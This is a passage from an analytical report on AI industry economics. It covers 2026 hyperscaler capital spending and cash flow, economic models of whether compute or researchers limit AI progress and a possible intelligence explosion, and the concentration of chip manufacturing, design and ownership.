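Cloud companies have similar ties to the laboratories. Amazon owns part of Anthropic and rents chips to it. In the second quarter of 2026, Amazon reported $53.4 billion of other income before tax, mainly from its investments in Anthropic. Gains like this raise reported profit but provide no cash until the company sells the stake. Alphabet's profit for the first half was $174.8 billion, but $135.8 billion of that was net gains on securities, and its operations brought in $84.9 billion of cash.

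### The market's reaction

Alphabet's shares fell almost 13% on 29 October, the day after its results. The fall was the company's worst in a single trading day and erased about $500 billion of its market value (Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). Amazon's shares fell about 7% in late trading that evening. The four companies lost a combined $900 billion that day, according to Business Standard.

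Investors had reasons besides capex to sell. Growth in Google's search revenue slowed to 12%, from 17% in the previous quarter, and investors feared that AI answers were replacing ordinary searches. Alphabet also lost $8.7 billion on its investments, and Intel warned of weak PC sales the same day. When Meta reported results eight days earlier, its shares initially rose by as much as 7% despite negative free cash flow.

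Microsoft's shares, by contrast, rose after its results. CNA's *Microsoft's cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* reports free cash flow about $10 billion above forecasts. But Microsoft's cash capital spending was $6.5 billion below forecast, by Freedom Bunker's figures, because outside suppliers delivered some capacity late. Delayed payments may therefore account for up to two thirds of the extra free cash flow.

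The companies say customers are buying new capacity as fast as the companies can install it. In the third quarter, Google Cloud's revenue grew 103% to $30.7 billion, Microsoft's Azure grew 48% to $33.2 billion and AWS grew 39% to $46.0 billion, its fastest growth in nearly five years. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said the company installs an AI chip about every 14 seconds, which comes to more than two million a year.

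Together the three cloud businesses took in about $39 billion more than in the same quarter of 2025, or almost $160 billion over a full year. AWS and Google Cloud keep a little over a third of their revenue as operating profit. If Azure does too, and the new revenue is as profitable as the old, the extra profit is nearly $60 billion a year. The three companies spent $338 billion on capex in 2025, so this would be a return of about 17% before tax. The estimate is crude because some of the capex went to warehouses, search and research, and some of the extra revenue came from older equipment.

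Whether that return is good enough depends largely on how long the chips stay useful. Companies depreciate a server by spreading its cost over its expected life. Alphabet put roughly $33 billion into servers and networking in the quarter, which adds about $5.5 billion a year to its costs over six years. If newer chips made the old ones uneconomic after three years, it would add $11 billion a year. Faster chips give companies a reason to buy, but they also shorten the time a purchase has to pay for itself.

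Depreciation also lags capex. Alphabet's depreciation rose 49% to $8.4 billion in the quarter, while its capex rose 114% to $51.4 billion. Most of its current spending has not yet reduced its reported profit.

### Forecasts for 2027

Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" in 2027 than in 2026, and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly", but neither has given a number. Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined $1 trillion unless the industry deliberately slows down.

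Bank of America estimates that hyperscalers' capex could reach $1.163 trillion in 2027, with a cash shortfall of about $163 billion, according to LaC News24. Goldman Sachs expects a further $400 billion of debt, according to the same article. Morgan Stanley forecasts $1.2 trillion of cloud capex worldwide, according to a headline linked from 陆 (2026), *微软最新财报出炉*. The two capex forecasts may cover different companies, so they don't confirm each other.

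Analysts polled by Fiscal.ai expect Alphabet's free cash flow to stay negative until the quarter ending in September 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). Oracle, a smaller cloud company, expects its capital spending to peak in this financial year and the next. It has also promised to raise no more than $20 billion in additional financing for AI through its 2030 financial year.

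### Power, memory and the timing of spending

Companies can't use the chips they buy until they have enough power to run them. Colossus needed about 1,500 watts for each of its chips, including cooling and networking. A chipmaker can deliver a chip within months of an order, but a new power line or power plant can take years. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, said in a podcast interview in late 2025 that the company could end up with chips but no powered building to plug them into.

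A company short of power has reason to delay its chip orders, since chips lose value while they sit in a warehouse. It also has reason to reserve sites, electricity and rented capacity years ahead. Alphabet's large commitments, for example, include energy and leases. Chips arrive all at once when a site opens, so capital spending rises in jumps.

Memory affects the price as well as the timing. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, said the company's capital spending included higher memory and storage costs. If those costs made the quarter's short-lived assets 10% more expensive, about $3 billion of the $34 billion spent on them bought no extra computing power. AI servers also compete with PCs for memory. Microsoft's revenue from Windows licenses and devices fell 22%, partly because higher memory costs had raised PC prices.

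Late deliveries and late payments make single quarters hard to interpret. Microsoft expected to spend $50 billion in the third quarter but spent $45.2 billion, and then cut its forecast for the year from $175 billion to $170 billion. Amazon spent about $20 billion more than analysts expected. At the end of June, Alphabet had $29.1 billion of property and equipment on its books that it hadn't yet paid for, up from $10.6 billion a year earlier. Some of the cash it spent in the third quarter probably paid for machines that were already running.

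Guidance for 2026 implies further jumps in spending at Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft. To meet it, Alphabet has to spend $63 billion to $73 billion in the fourth quarter, Meta $49 billion to $59 billion and Microsoft about $52 billion. Amazon spent $76 billion in the third quarter and has only about $48 billion left in its forecast, so it will either cut its quarterly spending by more than a third or exceed the forecast.

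### Do faster chips drive the spending?

The simplest argument that they do is about price. If a new chip does more work per dollar, some projects that used to cost too much become worthwhile. Total spending then rises as long as demand responds strongly enough. Economists measure the response by the price elasticity of demand, e, roughly the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. If e stays constant,

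**total spending ∝ price^(1 − e)**

When the price elasticity of demand for computing power, e, is above one, a lower price leads to higher spending. With performance per dollar improving by 30% a year, price alone could explain the 67% rise in capex in 2025 only if e were about 3, meaning that buyers would want eight times as much computing power if the price halved.

Amazon's results contain a hint that demand for AI services could be that elastic. The number of tokens used on Bedrock, the AWS service for using AI models, rose nearly 17-fold in a year, and spending on it by the largest US companies rose nearly sevenfold. If both figures applied to the same customers, the price per token would have fallen by almost 60%, and the elasticity would also be about 3. But they don't cover the same customers, and the mix of models changed too.

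Cheaper computing is a weaker explanation for why capex grew faster in 2026, because memory became more expensive. Companies would have had to want more computing power even at the old price.

Scaling laws give companies one reason to spend more on training, since a larger run should produce a better model even when chips don't get cheaper. Research, training and internal use take up most of Anthropic's compute bill, and Anthropic rents its chips from companies such as Amazon and Google. Meta has a comparatively small cloud business, so the $35 billion it spends each quarter must be mostly for its own models, advertising and apps. Even that spending isn't clear evidence for scaling, because Meta says that Muse, its new AI model, needs a great deal of computing power to run.

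Demand for serving explains why companies would pay more than usual for chips. Hood said in October that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply. Alphabet's decision to rent expensive capacity from others is stronger evidence, because a company with idle chips wouldn't do that. There are also signs of weaker demand. The value of new contracts Microsoft signed with businesses in the quarter fell 12%, and its backlog of signed work stayed at about $677 billion, though that was still 73% more than a year before.

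Nvidia's H100 went on sale in the autumn of 2022, and OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Nvidia's data-center revenue grew 41% in the year to January 2023 and then more than tripled. Because a much better chip and a very popular product arrived within weeks of each other, either could account for the jump.

Different figures would support each explanation:

| Explanation | What should happen if it is the main cause | Figures needed |
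|---|---|---|
| Cheaper computing | Spending slows when the price per operation stops falling | Number of chips bought and price paid, by quarter |
| Returns to larger models | Training and experiments keep their share of chip time, even at developers that lose money | Chip-hours by purpose |
| Unmet demand for serving | New chips fill up quickly, and growth slows when waiting lists disappear | Share of chips in use, and orders by type of customer |

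On the published figures, unmet demand is the best-supported explanation for the three cloud companies' spending in 2026, and cheaper computing on its own is the weakest. The causes also work together, because without faster chips, serving a large model to hundreds of millions of people might cost more than they would pay, which would reduce demand.

Cloud companies' revenue figures don't separate training models from running them for users. When OpenAI or Anthropic rents chips to train its next model, the cloud company records the same kind of revenue as when a bank rents them to run a chatbot. Amazon, Google and Microsoft don't publish how much of their growth comes from AI laboratories, so increased spending on training can be mistaken for growth in the number of customers.

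## Whether more computing power speeds up research

More chips let a laboratory run more experiments at once, but research also needs people to come up with ideas, write code and interpret results. A laboratory that gets ten times as many chips but no extra staff may run out of experiments worth running.

### How well chips can replace researchers

Economists describe this trade-off with a production function, a formula that converts amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A common choice for AI research is

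**Y = (a × K^r + (1 − a) × L^r)^(1/r)**

Here Y is research output, K is compute, L is research labor and a is the weight of compute. The exponent r determines how easily one input can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r). This elasticity is the same for every mix of inputs, so economists call the formula the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function.

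If the elasticity of substitution between compute and labor is above one, the two are substitutes. A laboratory short of chips can make up for it with more researchers, who might plan each run more carefully or test ideas on smaller models. If it is below one, the two are complements, and extra researchers soon end up waiting for chips. If it is zero, the laboratory needs both in fixed proportions, and more of one alone adds nothing.

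Suppose a laboratory hires ten times as many researchers but keeps the same chips, and a is 0.5. If the elasticity is 2, then r is 0.5, and output rises to (0.5 + 0.5 × √10)² ≈ 4.3 times its old level. The table shows the results for other elasticities and for a hundredfold increase.

| Elasticity | Output with 10× the labor | Output with 100× the labor | Output with 10× the labor and 10× the chips |
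|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3× | 30× | 10× |
| 1 | 3.2× | 10× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 1.8× | 2.0× | 10× |
| 0 | 1× | 1× | 10× |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a laboratory that hires more researchers without adding chips can at most double its output. Because a is 0.5, the formula gives researchers and chips equal weight, so the same figures apply to a laboratory that adds chips without hiring.

The elasticity matters most for very large increases in labor. No company could hire a hundred times as many good researchers, but it might be able to run that many copies of an AI system that does research. Some people therefore expect a software-only intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software, the better systems improve it further, and progress keeps accelerating without any new chips. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* sets out the skeptics'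 objection that once AI researchers have made every experiment as informative as it can be, the easy ideas run out, and finding new ideas takes more experiments and therefore more chips.

### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Their 27 observations span 2014 to 2024, and each covers one laboratory in one year.

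The method relies on prices. A laboratory that spends its research budget well will use more compute per employee when compute gets cheaper relative to wages, and the elasticity determines how much more:

**log(research compute ÷ staff) = constant + elasticity × log(wage ÷ price of compute)**

Whitfill and Wu collected data on staff numbers, wages and GPU rental prices per operation. They estimated that when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute, research compute per employee rose by about 2.58%, which would make compute and researchers strong substitutes.

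This version assumes that a given amount of compute is equally useful in any year. But a developer may learn little about a much bigger model from an experiment that was large enough to guide the design of GPT-2. Whitfill and Wu tried a second version, in which labor combines with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. The elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The formula doesn't allow a negative elasticity, so they read the result as roughly zero, which would make researchers and large experiments almost perfect complements.

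The two versions disagree because one prices compute by the operation and the other by the frontier-size experiment. In both, wages made up a shrinking share of research costs. The price of an operation fell a long way relative to wages, so compute's growing share suggests that laboratories were replacing labor with something cheaper. But training runs grew so fast that the price of one frontier-size experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories still spent a growing share of their budgets on experiments, which suggests that they couldn't replace experiments with staff.

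The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory spent a third as much on research as on training every year, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI's estimate for the same company and year is about nine times as high. If the true ratio stayed constant, its size wouldn't affect the elasticity. If it changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. The second version is more vulnerable to this error, because a constant ratio means that the number of frontier experiments never changes in the data. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

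The first estimate is also sensitive to small changes in method. It drops to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. An estimate of 0.89 would mean that compute and labor are not substitutes, but its standard error is 0.10, so it is hard to distinguish from 1. The second estimate stays between −0.77 and 0.13 in all of their checks.

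In later work, Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They propose that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of labor and compute and compare the results. That would be expensive, so they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Forecasters have to make an assumption about how compute affects research. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that experimental compute is the only input to better algorithms. An AI model's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Under this assumption, if compute grows half as fast, time horizons also grow half as fast. The paper calls the assumption contestable. The assumption also rules out a software-only explosion, in which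 algorithms improve faster and faster without more compute.

### When one improvement pays for the next

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI is already speeding up AI research enough for progress to keep accelerating without any growth in staff or chips.

They model this as a loop with three links. A better model makes research more productive. More productive research finds better algorithms, meaning methods that reach the same capabilities with less training compute. Better algorithms then produce a better model. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the whole loop is the product:

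**return to research × response of research to capabilities × response of capabilities to algorithms > 1**

If the product is above one, each round of improvement is proportionally larger than the last. If it is below one, progress slows unless somebody adds staff or chips.

To estimate the return to research, they divide the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Both roughly triple each year, so the return is about one. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests in one score. Historically, every tenfold increase in training compute has gone with about 15 more points on the index, an elasticity of 6.5 in their units. Better algorithms should have the same effect as more compute, so they use 6.5 for the last link.

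They have almost no direct evidence for the middle link, which is how much one extra point on the index raises research productivity. The other links multiply to 6.5, so the product of all the links exceeds one if the middle link is above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. One extra point would therefore have to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have passed this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 had made its research that much more productive.

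To see how close developers are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scored 16 points lower. Studies from around that time didn't clearly show that AI made engineers faster. In April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

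Even the 9% is probably too high, because it depends on people's own estimates of how much faster they work. Cunningham and colleagues think a fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. Labor is also only one part of research, so making researchers four times as productive doesn't produce four times as much research. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, surveyed technical workers and got self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2% to 4% per point.

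However, the estimate is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had risen 100-fold in six months. If the last few points on the index had a much larger effect than the first few, developers could be closer to the threshold than the average suggests.

The threshold could also be wrong, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve, and published estimates of that rate differ widely. The table applies Cunningham and colleagues' condition to the estimates they list, assuming that research inputs still triple each year.

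| Estimate of algorithmic progress | Growth in efficiency per year | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, small models | 1.5× | 42% |
| Pre-training, frontier models | 2.5× | 18% |
| Pre-training, the figure they use | 3× | 15% |
| All stages of training, lower estimate | 3.5× | 13% |
| All stages of training, higher estimate | 10× | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% per point would be enough. If OpenAI's agents have recently made research inputs grow much faster than threefold, the threshold rises again.

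Passing the threshold for acceleration wouldn't guarantee that the acceleration lasts. Suppose a training run consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI cut that process's compute use to zero, training would only become twice as efficient, and progress would then slow to the rate at which the other process improves. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts of this kind because AI will probably be much better at some parts of the work, such as making code run faster, than at others.

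Progress can still be fast below the threshold. The condition holds staff and chips constant, but in practice better models bring in revenue that pays for more of both. For now, this is the main way AI progress funds further progress, and it depends on buying chips.

### Why cheaper AI researchers may matter more than smarter ones

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models that describe AI progress with a single number. In such models, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one, so some number of first-year computer science students could do the work of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

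Tadepalli separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does per unit of compute on those tasks. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit the overall pace. If only capability improves, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and the number of AI researchers they can run doesn't grow. Research can therefore keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips only if both improve.

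For capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. METR also recorded how long people took on its 96 test tasks. If research work is spread over short and long tasks in the same way, each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. After subtracting the part of the trend due to bigger training runs, Tadepalli gets a return of 3.45, against a threshold of one. The return for efficiency is 1.07, barely above the threshold. The 95% ranges are wide, running from 0.60 to 8.22 for capability and from 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency.

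In 200,000 simulations with inputs drawn from plausible ranges, both returns were above one 49% of the time. Tadepalli cautions that this isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges reflect how widely the published estimates vary. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. The result depended mostly on how fast AI gets cheaper to run at a given level of performance. Acceleration never happened in the fifth of simulations where this was slowest, and it happened 85% of the time in the fifth where it was fastest. Tadepalli's four sources for this input give rates from 9% to more than threefold a year.

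Cunningham and colleagues' answer can also reverse depending on the estimate of algorithmic progress, so better measurements of that progress would help more than another economic model. The two analyses differ slightly, since Tadepalli focuses on the cost of running an AI model and Cunningham and colleagues on the cost of training one.

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. Its chips only run AI researchers, who never have to wait for a training run. The 49% figure therefore doesn't include the bottleneck that Whitfill and Wu's second estimate suggests. If experiments are hard to replace, the true conditions for an explosion are stricter than in this model.

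### What researchers say slows them down

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports March 2024 interviews with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that every employee had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. This would provide 900 times as much labor, while compute would keep growing at its usual rate.

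Most of the five researchers said the main constraint was how long experiments take to run. One said that a backlog of jobs was already waiting for chips. The researchers guessed that progress would be between 2 and 20 times as fast, and stressed their uncertainty. In the CES formula with equal weights, 900 times the labor doubles output at an elasticity of 0.5 and raises it 20-fold at about 0.93. The guesses therefore imply that labor and compute are complements, though possibly only weak ones. This conversion is crude because it assumes that the pace of progress rises in proportion to research output.

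They expected extra labor to help small experiments most, because writing the code takes up much of the time in a small experiment, while waiting for the run takes up more in a large one. Large runs also lose little time to bugs, because teams find most of them at small scale. It is less certain how well small experiments can stand in for large ones. One researcher pointed out that reinforcement learning from human ratings works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but may not improve GPT-2. Whitfill and Wu's second version is closer to the truth if many useful techniques behave like this, and their first is closer if most results carry over from small models.

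Larger studies put more weight on ideas. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Sixteen discussed possible limits on automating research, and compute came up as one in 11 interviews and data in five. Fifteen distinguished between having ideas and carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought the hard part was telling good ideas from bad ones, since AI can already produce plenty of both.

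Eight researchers had said much the same the year before in Owen's *Automation of AI R&D* (2024). They expected AI to take over engineering before it could generate good ideas.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a much larger survey, which asked published AI researchers to imagine that each of five inputs had been half as large over the previous decade. They thought that a slower fall in the cost of computing would have held back progress most, and that halving researcher effort or progress in algorithms would have mattered least. But the differences between the inputs were fairly small, and unusually many people answered 0% or 100%, so some may have misunderstood the question.

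All of this evidence is opinion. Forethought found its five interviewees through professional contacts and thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. Field and colleagues recruited ten of their interviewees through contacts and recommendations. Researchers at companies with very large clusters may also experience a chip shortage differently from academics who have never had such clusters. Even so, very few people in these studies thought that chips or researchers alone would be enough.

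### When research labor runs on chips

Models of research usually treat labor as people and compute as machines, but an AI agent that writes code for an experiment uses chips to do a researcher's work.

According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), the semiconductor industry needs about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s to keep up its historical rate of improvement. By contrast, a developer with AI systems as good as human researchers could run 20 times as many copies of them within hours by taking chips from other work, though the paper notes that those copies would still have to run experiments.

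In the CES formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and a fixed human staff, doubling the number of chips raises output by only a third. If agents do all the research and the developer splits its new chips evenly between running agents and running experiments, both inputs double, and so does output, even though labor and experiments are complements. However, using more chips to run agents leaves fewer for experiments.

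AI agents aren't yet good enough to do open-ended research on their own. In the two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents reviewed the literature, fixed GPU software, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote up the results, and people stepped in only for practical matters such as passwords. The agents' research judgment was weaker than their engineering. Human experts who read the agents' papers criticized them for drawing broad conclusions from a few experiments and for poorly justified training data.

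Faster chips didn't fix this problem in another test. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) describes rerunning eight research tasks with OpenAI's Codex agent on eight H100s instead of Nvidia's slower A6000 workstation GPUs. The papers' average score fell from 4.51 to 4.26, and the paper concludes that the agent's experiment design limited the results. The test covered only three attempts per task, and the scores came from an automated reviewer that rates agents' papers more generously than people do, so the drop means little, but a large benefit from the faster chips would probably still have shown up.

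More agents don't automatically produce more research. METR let agents work on a public contest to train a small GPT-2 model as fast as possible. Human contestants reported that each 1% of speedup cost about $2,500 in labor. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found their first improvements far more cheaply, but stopped making much progress after spending a few thousand dollars per run. The contest is a hard test because it is old and its easy gains may already have been gone. Still, the result suggests that copies of the same agent run out of ideas together.

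Agents' judgment shows signs of improving. Anthropic compared its models' decisions about research with those of its own researchers. Models released in 2025 made the better choice half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026.

Anthropic estimates that in August 2026 Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company sorted the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took, and rated how far Claude had automated it. It used its own models for the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the results.

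Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) covers Anthropic's August risk report. In that report, Anthropic said that Claude writes most of its production code and significantly speeds up its research, but the company didn't yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI.

If writing code takes 40% of a project and AI makes it instant, the other 60% remains, so the project finishes at most 1.7 times as fast. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that the bottleneck at Anthropic has moved to human code review, because people have to check all the code Claude produces. Waiting for training runs would limit the speedup in the same way, and faster chips would shorten only that wait.

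The August statement also suggests that developers are further from self-sustaining acceleration than previously estimated. If Claude made Anthropic's research less than twice as fast, its speed rose by at most about 4% for each of the 16 index points that Cunningham and colleagues considered. In their model, self-sustaining acceleration requires 15% per point.

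## Who makes the chips, who owns them and who uses them

A laboratory that wants ten times as many chips has to get them through a supply chain in which some stages have only one supplier. Concentration among the companies that make AI chips is a different problem from concentration among those that own or use them. Nvidia designed about two thirds of the AI computing power sold by the end of 2025 but owns very little of it. Google owned the most, while OpenAI owned almost none but may have used more than any other developer.

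### How an H100 gets made

Nvidia designs the H100 but has no chip factory. TSMC, a contract manufacturer in Taiwan, prints the circuits on silicon wafers with machines from ASML, a Dutch company. TSMC then joins each processor to memory from another supplier, and server makers build the finished accelerators into servers. Most other leading accelerators are made the same way. The main exception is Huawei's, which come from Chinese factories that don't have ASML's best machines.

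| Stage | Suppliers | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML | 100% |
| Manufacturing with those machines | TSMC, Samsung, Intel and a few memory makers | TSMC about 70% of all contract chipmaking, mid-2025 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | 62%, 21% and 17%, mid-2025 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, with smaller rivals such as Intel, ASE and Amkor | TSMC has most of the market for AI chips |
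| Design | Nvidia, Google, AMD, Amazon, Huawei | Nvidia about 65%, Google nearly 20%, end of 2025 |

The manufacturing and memory shares are estimates by the market research firms TrendForce and Counterpoint and may have changed since. The design shares are based on Epoch AI's estimates that Nvidia had sold more than 13 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million from all designers.

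The H100 has 80 billion transistors on 814 square millimeters. TSMC prints features that small with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometers. ASML's machine makes this light by firing a laser at droplets of tin about 50,000 times a second. Glass lenses would absorb the light, so the machine steers it with extremely smooth mirrors from the German company Zeiss. ASML worked on EUV for about two decades before chipmakers began mass production with it in 2019, and it sold only 44 EUV machines in 2024. Nikon and Canon sell lithography machines that use longer wavelengths, but neither sells an EUV machine.

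Other chipmakers can buy ASML's machines, but learning to use them well takes years. A single defect can ruin a chip, and a larger chip is more likely to contain one. A common approximation is

**share of chips without a defect ≈ e^(−defects per cm² × area in cm²)**

If a factory leaves 0.1 defects per square centimeter, about 90% of chips one square centimeter in size are free of defects, but only 44% of chips as large as an H100 are. At three times that defect rate, the 44% falls to 9%. Nvidia eases the problem by putting 144 groups of cores on the chip and switching on only 132, so it can sell a chip with a few faulty groups. A new manufacturer lowers its defect rate mainly by making a lot of chips, but customers with large chips have little reason to order from it until the rate is low.

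High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of memory chips joined by thousands of vertical connections. The H100 gets its memory bandwidth from five stacks. One bad layer ruins a stack, which can then ruin the expensive processor next to it, so chip designers test each supplier's memory for months. Samsung, for decades the world's largest memory maker, spent more than a year trying to get its 12-layer HBM through Nvidia's tests, according to press reports in 2025.

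TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin silicon base that carries the wiring between them. It calls the method CoWoS, short for chip-on-wafer-on-substrate. In 2023 and 2024 TSMC could make more processors than it could package, which limited Nvidia's sales.

Chip design has attracted the most newcomers, because a designer can pay TSMC to make its chips instead of building a factory. So Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon all depend on TSMC. Anthropic uses chips from all four but still lists its reliance on TSMC as a significant vulnerability, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The risks Anthropic names include natural disasters, power failures and tension with China.

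### Why customers stay with Nvidia

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, a set of tools for writing general-purpose programs for GPUs, so that programmers no longer had to write their calculations as graphics operations. Nvidia has since added libraries for common jobs, such as cuDNN for neural networks and NCCL for moving data between GPUs. PyTorch, the software most researchers use to build models, relies on these libraries. When a researcher's code multiplies matrices on an Nvidia GPU, PyTorch calls a routine that Nvidia's engineers have tuned for that chip.

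A rival needs routines as good as Nvidia's for every operation a model uses, because one slow or faulty routine can hold up a training run. New methods also tend to reach Nvidia's chips first. FlashAttention, a 2022 technique that speeds up attention by moving less data, began as CUDA code and had to be rewritten before it was useful on other chips. Nvidia's large user base therefore keeps attracting more users.

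Google and Amazon both considered offering AMD's Instinct GPUs on their clouds and dropped the idea because customers showed little interest, according to Epoch AI. Software may not have been the only reason, since AMD's GPUs have also been slower than Nvidia's.

The cost of switching is mostly fixed, so it matters less to a large developer. Suppose a move to another chip takes 50 engineers a year and costs $25 million. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on compute recovers that cost within a year if the new chips are 0.25% cheaper. A developer that spends $50 million a year needs them to be 50% cheaper. CUDA therefore ties small developers to Nvidia much more tightly than large ones.

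The largest developers are spreading their orders among several kinds of chip. Exame's *Chips de IA* (2026) reports a count by Michael Cembalest of J.P. Morgan of the deals that large AI laboratories have announced for 2026 and later. Nvidia's GPUs account for 12.1 of about 44 gigawatts, or 28%. Custom chips developed with Broadcom account for 23%, AMD for 18%, Amazon's Trainium for 16% and Google's TPUs for 14%. The count covers only the plans of large laboratories, so it doesn't show that Nvidia's market share has fallen to 28%. The amount of computing per gigawatt also varies by chip.

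Cembalest thinks rivals are catching up mainly in inference, but a November 2026 estimate from Epoch AI suggests that Nvidia has a larger share of at least one kind of inference, running AI agents, than of peak computing power. The estimate, in Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, combines chip sales with an index of how many agents a chip can serve at once, which also takes memory and links into account. According to the breakdown on the Russian technology site iXBT, in *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), Nvidia's Blackwell chips made up 50% of the world's peak computing power in mid-2026 but about 73% of its capacity for running agents. Google's seventh-generation TPU made up about 14% of that capacity.

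The index is calculated from hardware specifications. When Epoch tested it on a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached only about half its calculated speed. If TPUs came closer to theirs, Nvidia's lead would be smaller.

### Google's TPUs reach outside customers

Until 2025, Google owned every TPU, and other companies could use them only by renting them through its cloud. In late 2025 and early 2026, Anthropic placed $21 billion of orders with Broadcom, which helps Google design the chips and supplies them. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, mentioned one gigawatt of TPU capacity for Anthropic in 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a TPU and its share of the server need about 1,700 watts, so a gigawatt can run about 600,000 of them. Google received about two million TPUs a year in 2024 and 2025, and some analysts expect more than four million for 2026. On those figures, Anthropic would get 10%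 to 20% of 2026's production.

In April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced a further agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPUs from 2027. Its prospectus has since disclosed the prices of these deals. Tom's Hardware lists about $161 billion in rent to Broadcom over five-year leases, at least $114.5 billion to Google, and another $125 billion to $150 billion for TPUs due between 2028 and 2031. Together these are just over half of the roughly $800 billion in compute deals that the outlet counted.

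TPUs give large developers an alternative to Nvidia, and therefore some bargaining power over price. SemiAnalysis estimates that owning and running a seventh-generation TPU costs Google 44% less per hour than a GB200 of similar peak speed. Outside customers save less because they also pay the profit margins of Google or Broadcom.

Google doesn't have enough TPUs for itself. One industry analyst says it has to install large numbers of Nvidia GPUs because it can't fill its data centers with its own chips. Every TPU that goes to Anthropic is one Google can't use for its Gemini models or its cloud. Google can also decide whether to renew a competitor's contract when it ends.

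### Why a few companies own most of the chips

Five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. As of late November 2026, this series still ended in December 2025. Google alone had about five million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost four million of them, with an interval of 3.1 to 4.5 million. The other hyperscalers rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

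Meta held about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. CoreWeave, the largest neocloud (a smaller cloud company that specializes in AI), held about 850,000. Chinese companies together held just over 5% of the world's total, excluding smuggled chips. More than 70% of the world's total is in the United States, according to Epoch figures cited in Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026).

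Custom chips explain part of this concentration. The five hyperscalers own about 60% of the Nvidia computing power sold, but Google owned all the TPUs and Amazon owns all the Trainium chips. Custom chips therefore spread accelerator design across more companies while concentrating ownership further. Nvidia has reason to dislike both effects, and it invests in neoclouds partly to keep a few powerful buyers from dominating the market.

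### How Epoch gets from revenue to chips

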